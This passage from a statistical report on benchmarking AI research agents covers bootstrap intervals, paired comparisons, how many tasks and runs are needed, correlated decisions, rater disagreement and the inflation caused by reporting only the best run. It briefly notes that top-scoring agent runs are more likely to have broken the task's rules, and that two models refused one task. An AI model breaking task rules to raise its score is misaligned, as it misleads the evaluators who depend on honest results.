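An interval that counts only run-to-run variation is still useful as a minimum test. *RecurSciBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific research agents that try to improve themselves, reports standard errors that count only this variation. One agent, EvoScientist, scored 0.5053 in its initial state and 0.5090 in an evolved state, with standard errors of 0.0058 and 0.0035. The gain is only about half the standard error of the difference (own calculation), so it is not established even for the benchmark's own tasks.

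Part of a benchmark can also be treated as fixed. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) built 387 scenarios in 15 mobile apps. They chose the apps deliberately, so they treat the apps as fixed and resample the scenarios within each one.

Treating tasks as a sample also requires some idea of the population they come from. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote all eight TasteVal tasks, and each had to have a continuous score and allow good progress on one processor within 40 hours. The natural population is other tasks they might have written under the same rules. Adding more such tasks would narrow the interval, but would not measure performance on research that needs a large cluster or has no clear measure of success.

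### The two-level bootstrap

The two-level bootstrap estimates both kinds of uncertainty by resampling tasks and then runs. For two agents with six runs on each of eight tasks, it works as follows:

1. Draw eight tasks at random from the eight, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Use the same draw for both agents.
2. For each drawn task, draw six of each agent's six runs at random, again with replacement.
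3. Calculate the average gap between the agents from the drawn runs.
4. Repeat these steps many times and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the gaps.

Jaffe and Sherburn use 1,000 repetitions. Resampling only the runs would leave out τ, and D'Oro and colleagues warn that this makes intervals much too narrow. Resampling all the runs as one pool would also be wrong, because attempts at one task share a goal, tools and environment, as *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) notes. That paper resamples whole tasks. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), which tests how well agents tune the settings of machine-learning programs, averages three seeds per task before resampling the tasks.

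The bootstrap is unreliable with six to eight tasks because, unlike the t distribution, it makes no allowance for the small number of tasks. If run noise is negligible and the true gaps are normally distributed, a nominal 95 percent bootstrap interval contains the true average about 89 percent of the time with eight tasks, 87 percent with six and 81 percent with four (own calculations). This agrees with what Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer found for the ordinary bootstrap in small samples.

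The two-level version also errs in the opposite direction, because each task's average already contains some run noise and resampling the runs adds that noise again. In the worked example, this would raise the typical bootstrap standard error from 0.215 to about 0.230 (own calculation), which happens to make up for most of the shortfall. The increase would not do so if σ were small or each agent had only one run per task.

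A single unusual task can also determine the interval's endpoints. Any given task is missing from 34 percent of the resamples and appears at least twice in 26 percent (own calculation). If an agent's lead comes mainly from one task, the interval largely reflects how often that task was drawn. *AgentHPOBench* found that its task-related uncertainty was most noticeable for methods whose gains came from a few tasks or categories.

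A simple check is to treat the average gap on each of the eight tasks as one observation and apply the t distribution. In the example, this gives an interval of ±0.51 log units, so the true ratio between the agents could be up to 1.7 times higher or lower than the observed one (own calculation). The t-test assumes that the gaps are roughly normally distributed, and eight tasks are too few to verify this.

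### What shared tasks cancel

In TasteVal, a model's multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn found that, as a result, most of the uncertainty in each model's score comes from resampling tasks. They also found that the errors are strongly correlated across models. For example, if the best human attempt on a task was weak, every model gets a high multiplier on it, and a resample that includes the task twice raises all the models' scores.

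A comparison on shared tasks, known as a paired comparison, removes the part of the error that both agents have in common:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is large when both agents do well on the same tasks and badly on the same tasks. Wang compares this to students' exam scores. If one student scores 50 percent on this year's exam and another scores 60 percent on last year's, the second may have had easier questions. If both had taken the same exam, the same gap would be stronger evidence that the second student is better.

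Jaffe and Sherburn tested Claude Opus 4.8 both as a Researcher directing the Coder and as a single agent, and their comparison shows how much pairing can help. The separate 95 percent intervals for the two multipliers were 0.45 to 1.78 and 0.38 to 1.80. If their errors were independent, the interval for the ratio would run from about 0.4 to 3.0, but the paired interval was 0.69 to 1.67. An unpaired comparison would need more than five times as many tasks to be as precise (own calculations). Two widely overlapping intervals in TasteVal's results therefore don't show that the models are indistinguishable.

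Both arms of that comparison used the same model, so the same tasks were especially likely to be hard in both. Pairing helped much less when Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0 kept 49 percent of its normal multiplier, with a paired interval from 19 to 104 percent. If the errors had been independent, the interval would have been about 18 to 137 percent (own calculation). Pairing probably helped less because hiding the scoring method hurt performance more on some tasks than on others. Pairing cancels differences in difficulty that affect both arms equally, but not task-to-task variation in the gap between the arms, which τ measures.

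The values in the worked example are assumptions, but they give standard errors close to those in these experiments. The paired interval for Claude Opus 4.8 corresponds to a standard error of about 0.23 in log units, and the formula gives 0.215. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared Claude Opus 5.0 on six tasks with a version that had to keep thinking between experiments. The ratio was 1.38, with an interval from 0.86 to 2.18, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.24, and the formula gives 0.25 (own calculations). Other combinations of τ and σ would fit just as well.

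Pairing works only if both agents attempt the same tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks, so Jaffe and Sherburn also scored every model on the other seven. The two multipliers barely changed, from 2.30x to 2.25x and from 1.72x to 1.68x.

### How large the two parts are in practice

Wang measured both parts of the noise for more than 100,000 pairs of language models. In paired comparisons, repeated answers usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions, which at first seems the opposite of what TasteVal found. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per problem reduces it to between 2 and 4.

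The two findings are compatible. TasteVal's is about the score of a single model, which includes all the differences in difficulty between tasks, while Wang's is about the gap between two models after pairing has removed most of those differences. TasteVal also averages six runs per task. In the worked example, run noise would make up 74 percent of the squared standard error with one run per task, about half with three, and only 32 percent with six (own calculations). The first few repeats therefore reduce the error much more than later ones. Wang's data come from answers that are either right or wrong, so these proportions may not apply to research scores.

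In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents speed up existing programs, the noise between runs averaged out over many tasks. An agent's result on one task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average between three runs, but its score on the whole benchmark had a standard deviation of only 0.6 to 3.9 points. The same agents came first, second and last in every run. But all three runs used the same tasks, so this doesn't show that the ranking would hold on different tasks.

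In the broadest published breakdown, *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly 30,000 runs on nine agent benchmarks. They calculated the reliability of each ranking, which is the share of score variance that reflects lasting differences between the things ranked. A reliability of 1 means that new tasks would not change the ranking. For complete agents, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994.

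These benchmarks have 33 to 307 tasks, though. If a 50-task benchmark has a reliability of 0.95, an eight-task version would have a reliability of only about 0.75 (own calculation). The agents in the study also differ widely in ability, which makes the overall ranking easier to reproduce, but neighbouring models were often so close that either could be better.

Reliability was much lower when Hardy and colleagues ranked the underlying models, ranging from 0.148 to 0.841 across benchmarks, because a model's position depended on its scaffold. Since each benchmark covered only two or three scaffolds, even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Supporting a claim about a model, as opposed to an agent, therefore requires testing with more scaffolds.

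The variety of tasks matters as well as their number. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of model rankings across different kinds of work from 0.44 to 0.75. Their data rarely include repeated runs of the same model and scaffold on the same task, so they could not separate run noise from an agent's particular strengths on individual tasks or determine how many runs to make per task.

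An evaluator can estimate τ and σ in a pilot study, then calculate the standard error for other numbers of tasks and runs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends this as a diagnostic tool rather than a mechanical rule. For research agents, τ is harder to estimate than σ. Even if a pilot measured the true gap on each of eight tasks perfectly, the real τ could be anywhere from 0.66 to 2.0 times the estimate (own calculation).

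The pilot also has to keep tasks separate. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) warns that pooling raw scores from several tasks makes differences in difficulty look like differences between agents. It also distinguishes variation caused by runs that never make a genuine attempt from variation among runs that do. An agent whose σ comes mainly from runs without a genuine attempt may need a more reliable scaffold more than extra runs.

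### When tasks are expensive to build

If tasks were free, the best design for a fixed number of runs would always be one run on each of as many tasks as possible. But someone has to write and check every task, and perhaps pay experts to attempt it. For two agents and a fixed budget, the standard error is smallest when

R = (σ/τ) × √(cost of a new task / cost of one run)

The more a task costs relative to a run, the more runs it is worth making on each task. This follows from minimizing the squared standard error for a given total cost (own derivation).

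By Jaffe and Sherburn's figures, a TasteVal task costs roughly $22,000 (30 hours of design at their experts' hourly pay, plus two expert attempts), and a run by their best model costs $282. With the values of τ and σ assumed above, about 11 runs per task gives the smallest standard error for a given budget. Any number from 6 to 20 keeps the squared standard error within 8 percent of its minimum, but a single run per task would make the standard error about 57 percent larger for the same money (own calculations).

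The best number of runs per task falls when many agents attempt the same tasks, because the agents share the cost of building each task while the cost of running it grows with each agent. For 20 agents, the best number is about three (own calculation). A team that builds a benchmark for one comparison should therefore run each task more times per agent than a team that builds one for a long list of models. A team that can't build tasks can only add runs, and in the worked example its standard error would not fall below 0.177.

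## How many runs would show that one agent prioritizes better than another?

A study the size of TasteVal, with eight tasks and six runs per task for each agent, can reliably detect an advantage in directing experiments only if it is about twofold or larger. Detecting an advantage of 1.38x would take about 26 tasks, or 156 runs per agent (own calculations). The four best models in TasteVal's main comparison are within a factor of 1.8 of each other, so a study of this size could easily miss real differences between them.

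### A few decisive choices

Prioritization is harder to compare than final scores because those scores also reflect execution and luck, and because a run contains few choices that matter much. Jaffe and Sherburn found that only 43 percent of Claude Fable 5.1's runs and 21 percent of GPT-5's improved their chosen submission after the first 30 of 40 processor hours. In the other runs, choices made before the last ten processor hours had already determined the score.

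One bad choice can waste weeks of competent work. *Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) collected the records of 26 projects in which agents did research for weeks or months with corrections from senior researchers. In one project, a small language model scored zero on three groups of programming problems, and the agent planned to repeat the test with a larger model. The senior researcher told it to keep the small model and find suitable tasks instead. A later audit found that the scoring program had never extracted the answers from the model's text. Regrading the same outputs showed that 70 of the 480 answers marked wrong were right. With that scoring program, the agent could have carried out its original plan perfectly and learned nothing about the larger model's ability.

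The invented agent from earlier begins each run by choosing between a good direction (70 points on average) and a poor one (40 points). Suppose it picks the good direction half the time, while a second agent picks it 70 percent of the time and otherwise works equally well. An evaluator who could see each choice and knew which direction was good would need about 90 runs of each agent to tell them apart. With only the final scores, the evaluator would need about 100 runs of each if everything after the choice adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 points, and about 265 if the standard deviation is 20 points (own calculations). Reducing this noise helps, but it can't bring the number below about 90, because each run contains only one decisive choice.

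Execution can also change how good a choice looks. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) had six models read recent papers on language processing and propose small follow-up experiments. Separate agents carried out the experiments, and three other model instances judged the results. The judges found 18 percent of the experiments implemented by Claude Opus 5.5 unsound, compared with 3 percent of those implemented by GPT-6.1 Sol. The two models implemented different proposals, which may explain part of the gap. TasteVal avoids this kind of systematic advantage by using a fixed Coder.

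### What TasteVal can distinguish

The table shows some of Jaffe and Sherburn's main results, with 95 percent intervals in brackets. A multiplier of 1x matches the best human attempt on each task.

| Model | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
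| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 (0.71–1.15) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 (0.05–0.24) | 0.37 (0.11–0.79) |

Of these models, only Claude Opus 5.5 has an interval for the compute multiplier that lies entirely above 1x. Each interval compares a model with the human baseline, so this doesn't show that Opus 5.5 prioritizes better than Fable 5.1, whose interval includes 1x. Comparing the two models requires an interval for the ratio of their multipliers.

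The observed ratio is 2.30/1.72, or 1.34. If the two models' errors were independent, the 95 percent interval for this ratio would be about 0.5 to 3.8. With the standard error that Jaffe and Sherburn found in a paired comparison on eight tasks, the interval would be about 0.86 to 2.1 (own calculations). Both intervals include 1, so the data would be consistent with either model being better.

Overlapping intervals don't show that two models are equal, either. The intervals for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.0 overlap over most of their length, but Jaffe and Sherburn found a statistically significant difference between the two models on six tasks. With a standard error typical of these paired comparisons, an observed ratio of about 1.6 is large enough to be significant on six tasks (own calculation), while the two models' multipliers in the table differ by a factor of 1.8.

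The ranking of the models also depends on the measure. GPT-6 Astra is slightly behind Claude Fable 5.1 in compute but slightly ahead in final scores. Neither gap is large enough to show which model prioritizes better.

Jaffe and Sherburn report two paired ratios, each comparing the same model in two setups. The ratio was 1.38 (0.86–2.18) on six tasks when Claude Opus 5.0 had to think more. It could not sit idle between experiments until it had generated 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It used the time to search the literature more widely, predict results in numbers and write down when it would stop an experiment early. The ratio was 1.05 (0.69–1.67) on eight tasks when Claude Opus 4.8 directed the Coder instead of working alone.

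Readers can't recover such ratios by dividing the published multipliers. Dividing the 2.11x multiplier for the thinking version of Claude Opus 5.0 by the ordinary version's 1.29x gives 1.64 instead of 1.38, probably because the ordinary version's multiplier covers all eight tasks and the thinking version's covers only six.

### From an interval to a number of tasks

A published interval contains enough information to plan a new study. The interval from 0.69 to 1.67 has a width of 0.88 in log units, which is ln(1.67) − ln(0.69). A 95 percent interval spans 3.92 standard errors (2 × 1.96), so the standard error is 0.88/3.92, or about 0.225. The smallest difference that a study can detect with 80 percent power is 2.80 standard errors, which here is 0.63 log units, or a ratio of about 1.9 (own calculations).

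With so few tasks, this figure needs the small-sample correction. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, includes it in the formula:

minimum detectable difference = (t₀.₉₇₅ + t₀.₈₀) × s/√n

Here n is the number of tasks, s is the standard deviation of the differences between tasks, and the t values come from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For eight tasks, the t values add up to 3.26 instead of 2.80, which raises the minimum detectable ratio from 1.9 to 2.1 (own calculation).

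The same steps give the number of tasks the thinking experiment would have needed. Its interval implies a standard error of 0.237, so if the true ratio were 1.38, a study of that size would have detected it only about 27 percent of the time. For 80 percent power, the standard error would have to fall to ln(1.38)/2.80, or 0.115. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, the study would need 4.3 times as many tasks, or about 26 instead of 6. With the correction for small samples, it would need 28 (own calculations).

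More runs on the same six tasks would probably not be enough. With the variation between tasks assumed in the previous section, the standard error could not fall below 0.20 (own calculation).

The next table gives the number of tasks needed for other true ratios, with six runs per task for each agent and 80 percent power. The correction for small samples adds about two tasks to each number (own calculations).

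| True ratio between agents | Tasks needed, based on the single-agent comparison | Tasks needed, based on the thinking comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 352 | 292 |
| 1.2 | 97 | 80 |
| 1.38 | 31 | 26 |
| 1.5 | 20 | 17 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 |

These numbers are based on the assumptions that new tasks would resemble the existing ones, that log ratios are roughly normally distributed, and that the true ratio is 1.38. The data fit anything from a small loss to more than a doubling. The standard errors are also uncertain because they come from only six or eight tasks.

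Comparing two different models would probably take more tasks than the table suggests, because both standard errors come from comparing a model with itself. Models from different developers may differ more in their strengths, which would make the gap between them vary more from task to task.

Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, with an interval from 1.7 to 5.0 months. At that rate, the multiplier grows by the ratio of 1.9 in about 2.7 months (own calculation). An eight-task benchmark can therefore distinguish a new leading model from one released about three months earlier, but often not from a rival released in the same month. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in the multiplier of any particular model.

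### When the agent doesn't know the metric

Real projects rarely provide a validation score as clean as TasteVal's, so deciding how to measure progress is part of prioritizing well. To test this, Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four tasks to hide the validation data, the scores and the scoring method from the Researcher, and told it only that a hidden score existed. Two models then made six runs on each task.

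Claude Opus 5.0 kept 49 percent of its normal multiplier (19–104 percent), and Claude Opus 4.5 kept 40 percent (13–110 percent), falling from 0.14x to 0.057x. Although the multipliers roughly halved, neither drop was statistically significant.

Four tasks were too few to reliably detect drops of the size observed. Given the standard errors implied by the models' intervals, the study would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop only if Claude Opus 5.0 had fallen to about 30 percent of its normal multiplier, or Claude Opus 4.5 to about 22 percent. If the observed drops are accurate, detecting either would take about 12 tasks, or 14 with the correction for small samples (own calculations). The agreement between the two models adds some support, but less than a second independent study would, because both attempted the same four tasks.

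However, four tasks were enough to separate the two models. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier was about eight times that of Claude Opus 4.5 with the metric visible and more than nine times with it hidden, and the models' intervals did not overlap in either case. Judging from the transcripts, the gap with the metric hidden may be partly due to the test sets the models built for themselves. Both models built them in almost every run, but Opus 5.0 often used public data that matched its guess about the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data. Scores on Opus 4.5's test sets often predicted the hidden score poorly.

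The human baseline comes from attempts in which the experts could see the metric. The lower multipliers therefore underestimate how well the models would compare with experts who also worked without it.

### Scoring decisions one at a time

Claude Opus 5.5 proposed about 990 experiments in its 42 TasteVal runs (own calculation), but each run has only one final score, which leaves 42 observations on seven tasks. An evaluator who could tell whether each choice was good would have far more data from the same runs.

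Some choices, such as cancelling an experiment, are easy to count. In the best human attempts at the TasteVal tasks, researchers cancelled about 11 percent of the experiments they proposed. Claude Opus 5.5 cancelled 7 percent, Claude Fable 5.1 cancelled 3 percent and GPT-6 Astra cancelled less than 1 percent (own calculations from Jaffe and Sherburn's averages). These rates don't show whether the cancelled experiments would have been useful.

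According to *Decision-Centric Research* (2026), a research decision is measurable if it recurs, can be posed as a question about the current state of the project, and has a defined form of answer and a defensible right answer to score against. The paper lists 24 types of decision and builds test questions for ten of them. The right answer is the hardest part to supply, because nobody sees how a project would have gone if the agent had chosen differently.

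*Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (2026) compares an agent's prediction of the next step in a project with the step the researchers actually took. A grader gives separate marks for the part of the project the step concerns, the type of action and the specific details. The reference answer is easy to obtain, but an agent that proposes a better step than the researchers took would lose marks.

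Sun and colleagues use corrections by senior researchers instead. In each of their 248 cases, a model chooses the better of two plans, the agent's original one and one based on the senior researcher's correction. The model can read the project's files as they stood before the correction. They reconstructed the corrected plans from the complete project histories, so they could check how the corrections had turned out.

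With this many cases, large differences between models are easy to see. GPT-6 Astra chose the corrected plan 59.5 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5 chose it 38.9 percent of the time. This gap is more than four standard errors even if the two models' errors are treated as independent (own calculation). Researchers with no previous connection to the projects chose the corrected plan 73.4 percent of the time.

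The gap depends on the setup, however. When the models saw only the two plans and none of the project's files, it shrank from 20.6 to 4.8 points, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 63.7 percent and Claude Opus 5 scoring 58.9 percent. The files contain the original agent's explanations, and models often accepted the agent's mistakes along with its evidence. In the faulty scoring program example, Claude Opus 5 accepted a note's claim that earlier checks had ruled out a scoring error.

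A model's answer in a single case is also unstable. Sun and colleagues asked five models to reconsider their choices, without telling them whether they had been right. The models changed about 29 percent of their answers (own calculation), correcting 422 errors and introducing 302 new ones. Judging an agent by one answer per decision therefore has the same weakness as judging it by one run per task.

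Sun and colleagues kept only cases on which the models' answers varied, so these percentages don't show how often the models judge research decisions correctly in general. The cases also test whether a model recognizes a better plan that someone else wrote, while an agent in a real run has to think of the plan first.

### Running every option

Kanke tries the experiments an agent ranks low as well as those it ranks high, so there is no need to guess what the rejected options would have produced. Six models each read seven papers, once working alone and once as a team. Each time, the agent proposed five experiments, predicted whether each result would pass a threshold it had set, and ranked the experiments by how worthwhile they were. Other agents then attempted all five, and three auditor models ranked the results by research value.

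The agents' top choice was also the auditors' favourite in 38 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent for a random pick. But it was only 3 percentage points better than taking the experiment the agent had written down first, with an interval from −8 to 15. Given that interval, a study of this size could reliably detect an advantage of about 16 points, while detecting one of 3 points would take well over a hundred papers (own calculations).

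Those figures combine all six models. Comparing two models is harder because each made at most 14 first choices, one alone and one as a team for each paper. If one model matched the auditors' favourite 38 percent of the time, another would have to match it about 83 percent of the time for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference (own calculation). Kanke ran each combination of model, paper and team setup only once, so the study does not show how much the proposals or rankings would change on a second run.

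Differences in the kind of experiment agents proposed were much easier to detect. Reviewers judged whether each proposal went beyond the paper in a way that few researchers would think of. The share of such proposals was 48 percentage points higher for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol than for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, with an interval from 29 to 66. It was higher on all seven papers. Seven papers can therefore be enough to show that agents favour different experiments, but not enough to show which agent chooses better among its own ideas.

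An experiment's outcome also doesn't reliably show how good the agent's choice of experiment was. Four agents proposed essentially the same experiment on one of the papers, and all three reviewers read all four results as support for the hypothesis. Three of the agents passed because they had set their threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points, while the fourth had set it at 8 points and failed, so counting passes would have given the lowest score to the agent with the strictest test.

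### Decisions in the same run are correlated

Scoring 24 decisions from one run usually gives much less information than scoring 24 independent decisions would, because an agent that misreads the problem at the start is likely to make several bad choices as a result. In one of Sun and colleagues' projects, an agent fitting a cloth simulation with six adjustable parameters fixed four of them at zero. It repeated this in every later run and eventually treated its own choice as a rule of the project.

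The loss of information follows from the variance of an average. Suppose a run contains m decisions, the score of each has variance v, and any two scores have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum consists of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρv. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average:

(v/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the decisions were independent, the variance would be v/m. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the design effect. With 24 decisions and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 23 × 0.3 = 7.9, so the 24 decisions carry as much information as about three independent ones (24/7.9).

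Longer runs add little information when decisions within a run are highly correlated. If that correlation is ρ, a run's decisions provide no more information than 1/ρ independent decisions, however many the run contains. When ρ is 0.3, the limit is about 3.3. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives this limit for people's ratings of AI answers. The correlation was negligible in its data because few ratings concerned the same request. Evaluators can't assume it is negligible in research runs, where decisions share a task, a history and an agent.

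The table shows the effect on a comparison between an agent that makes the right choice 60 percent of the time and one that does so 70 percent of the time. It assumes 24 decisions per run, perfect scoring and 80 percent power, and leaves out differences between tasks (own calculations).

| Correlation between decisions | Independent decisions a run is worth | Most that a run of any length is worth | Runs needed per agent |
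|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | no limit | 15 |
| 0.05 | 11 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 7.3 | 10 | 49 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 117 |

Even a weak correlation between runs can increase the number of runs needed. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), which studies errors in the notes that agents write for themselves, made ten runs on each of 36 facts. The correlation between runs on the same fact was 0.077. This gave a design effect of 1.69 and raised the number of runs needed in each group from 97 to 164.

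The correlation of 0.3 for decisions in a research run is an assumption. Sun and colleagues provide the closest evidence, as they calculated intervals both by resampling individual cases and by resampling whole projects. The project-based intervals were wider, and the squared width ratios imply design effects of about 1.2 to 1.8, depending on the model. With an average of 9.5 cases per project, the correlation would be at most about 0.02 to 0.09, and the 248 cases would be worth between 140 and 210 independent ones (own calculations).

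The correlation is probably higher in a real run. In the benchmark, the models judge each case in a new session, and senior researchers had already corrected some of the earlier mistakes in each project. When an agent works alone, its earlier choices affect its later decisions. Measuring the correlation would require scoring many decisions in many runs of one agent on the same task.

### When raters disagree

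Raters also often disagree about whether a choice was good. Kanke measured agreement between the three auditor models with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Across pairs of auditors, kappa ranged from 0.56 to 0.69 for an experiment's research value, but only from 0.09 to 0.32 for whether the experiment followed the original proposal. Two other judges had a kappa of 0.27 on whether an experiment was new.

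Judging an entire run seems to be harder. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), people labelled the failures in 50 runs by research agents. They agreed more on failures they could check, such as code that contradicted the final report, than on failures of judgement. The paper therefore presents its findings about the agents' depth of thought and adaptability as less certain.

Raters may also disagree about which decision mattered. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) asked language models to find the step at which a run went wrong. All four main judges picked the same step in only 3 of 57 runs, although at least two of them came within one step of each other in 56. One group of related models tended to pick early steps, while the other tended to pick late ones or find no mistake. Adding another judge from the same group would therefore provide little independent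 evidence.

Asking one judge repeatedly has a similar problem, because the judge tends to repeat its own errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses the design effect to calculate how many independent votes the repeated verdicts are equivalent to. The calculation has to treat correct and incorrect answers separately. A perfect judge would always accept correct answers and reject incorrect ones, and pooling the two groups would make this consistency look like correlated error.

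Rating errors make good and bad agents look more alike. In *Sci∏vot*, the new researchers agreed with the senior researchers' corrections 73.4 percent of the time. If a rater judged decisions correctly at that rate and was equally likely to misjudge good and bad choices, agents that choose well 60 and 70 percent of the time would appear to do so 54.7 and 59.4 percent of the time. Telling them apart would take about 1,750 independent decisions per agent, compared with 350 if the ratings had no errors (own calculations).

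With 24 independent decisions per run, this raises the number of runs from 15 to 73 per agent. With a correlation of 0.3, the number rises from 117 to about 175 (own calculations). The second increase is proportionally smaller because independent rating errors also weaken the correlation between the scores. However, if one rater judges an entire run too generously, the errors are no longer independent, and scoring more decisions from that run will not average them out.

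## What happens when only the best run is reported?

The sample sizes given so far assume that every run counts towards the result. An evaluator who reports only the best of several runs makes the agent look better than it usually is, and the exaggeration grows with the number of runs. The best of five normally distributed scores is on average 1.16 run-to-run standard deviations above the agent's mean. In the flight experiment, switching to a larger model improved the score by only 0.87 standard deviations. The best score is also the one most likely to come from a run that broke the rules.

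### How far the best run lies above the mean

In an invented example, agent A scores 40, 44, 52, 54 and 60 points in five runs, for a mean of 50, while agent B's mean is 56. If A's developer published only the 60 and B's developer published the mean, A would appear to lead by 4 points even though its mean is 6 points lower.

If scores are normally distributed, the better of two runs is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the agent's mean. This follows because the larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the distance between them. The average of two runs is, in expectation, the agent's mean, and the distance between them averages 2/√π, or 1.13, standard deviations, half of which is 0.56. For the best of three runs, the exact value is 3/(2√π), or 0.85, and for more runs it can be calculated numerically.

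The table compares these values with the gains that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured on the flight task. The second and third columns are this report's own calculations, and the third uses the task's standard deviation of 0.0107.

| Runs made | Expected best run above the mean, in standard deviations | Predicted gain (AUC) | Measured gain (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.0060 | not reported |
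| 3 | 0.85 | 0.0091 | 0.0081 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.0124 | 0.0114 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.0165 | 0.0136 |

The measured gains are somewhat smaller, partly because they compare medians and partly because very good runs were rarer than a normal distribution predicts. On average, each agent's best permitted run was 2.0 standard deviations above its mean, while the best of about 50 normally distributed scores would be about 2.25 above (own calculation).

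Reporting only the best of several runs can easily make an agent look better than it is. With the smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, the median score was 0.7385 for a single run and 0.7473 for the best of three. The larger GLM-5.3 had a median score of 0.7482 for a single run. A developer who published the best of three runs with the smaller model would therefore report almost the same score as a competitor who ran the larger model once.

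If scores are normally distributed and each model is run once, the smaller model scores higher about 27 percent of the time. If its developer runs it three times and reports only the best run, this rises to 49 percent, and with five runs it rises to 59 percent (own calculations). When two agents are equally good, the best of five runs by one beats a single run by the other five times in six, because each of the six runs is equally likely to be the highest.

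Reporting only the best run also hides differences in how well agents prioritize. In the two-peaked model, suppose one agent picks the good direction in 50 percent of its runs and another in 70 percent. If each makes three runs, the chance that at least one goes in the good direction is 87.5 percent for the first agent and 97.3 percent for the second (own calculation). The gap shrinks from 20 points to about 10. Repeated attempts compensate for poor choices, so a best-of-k score is a weak measure of how well an agent chooses.

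### Keeping the best run as a declared policy

A team that needs one good result can reasonably run an agent several times and keep the best output. This is best-of-k if the team sets the rule in advance and counts the cost of every run. The score then describes a larger system that includes the agent, its k attempts and the method for choosing among them.

The choice of run should rest on a validation score, and the final result should come from a separate test. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka examined such a policy for the flight task. The policy rejects attempts that break the rules or can't be scored, picks the program with the best score on the flights available to the agent, and reports that program's score on the hidden flights. At list prices, three attempts cost roughly $2 and ten roughly $8, not counting the work of checking them.

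Extra attempts helped mostly by protecting against a bad run. Going from one attempt to ten raised the 5th percentile of the delivered scores by 0.0240, but the 95th percentile by only 0.0076. Three attempts were enough for a useful improvement.

How much of the gain survives depends on how well the validation score predicts the score that matters. For normally distributed scores, the expected gain is

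gain = c × ρ × sd

Here c is the expected maximum from the table, ρ is the correlation between the two scores, and sd is the run-to-run standard deviation of the score that matters. On the hidden 2006 flights, the rank correlation was 0.99, so almost all of the gain from picking the best run carried over. On the 2007 flights, the correlation was 0.38 and the standard deviation was 0.0060. For the best of three runs, the formula predicts a gain of about 0.0019 AUC (own calculation), close to the measured 0.0022.

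If an evaluator uses the same noisy score to pick the best run and to report its result, the reported result includes noise that helped the run win. Suppose half of the variance between runs comes from the scoring. The best of five runs would then score 1.16 standard deviations above the mean on average, but its true quality would be only 0.58 standard deviations above the mean (own calculation). Scoring the winner again on fresh data removes this exaggeration.

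RE-Bench, published in 2024, evaluated research agents by best-of-k, the best score from k attempts, under different time budgets. The time budget matters because the same total number of hours could go to one long run or many short ones. Best-of-k suits a buyer who will also make several attempts, but it is a poor guide to what a single run will deliver.

Jaffe and Sherburn report best-of-k results separately from TasteVal's main results, which average all six runs. On six tasks, they take one, two or three runs, keep the one with the best validation score and report its multiplier on the hidden test. They plot that multiplier against the cost of all the runs, including discarded ones, so a reader can compare three runs of a cheap model with one run of an expensive model at the same total cost.

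### When nobody knows how many attempts there were

In selective reporting, a developer publishes the best result or results without saying how many runs there were or how the developer chose among them. A score of 60 might be from the only run or the best of fifty. Even if earlier studies have established the agent's standard deviation, a reader can't correct for the selection, because the correction depends on the number of runs, k.

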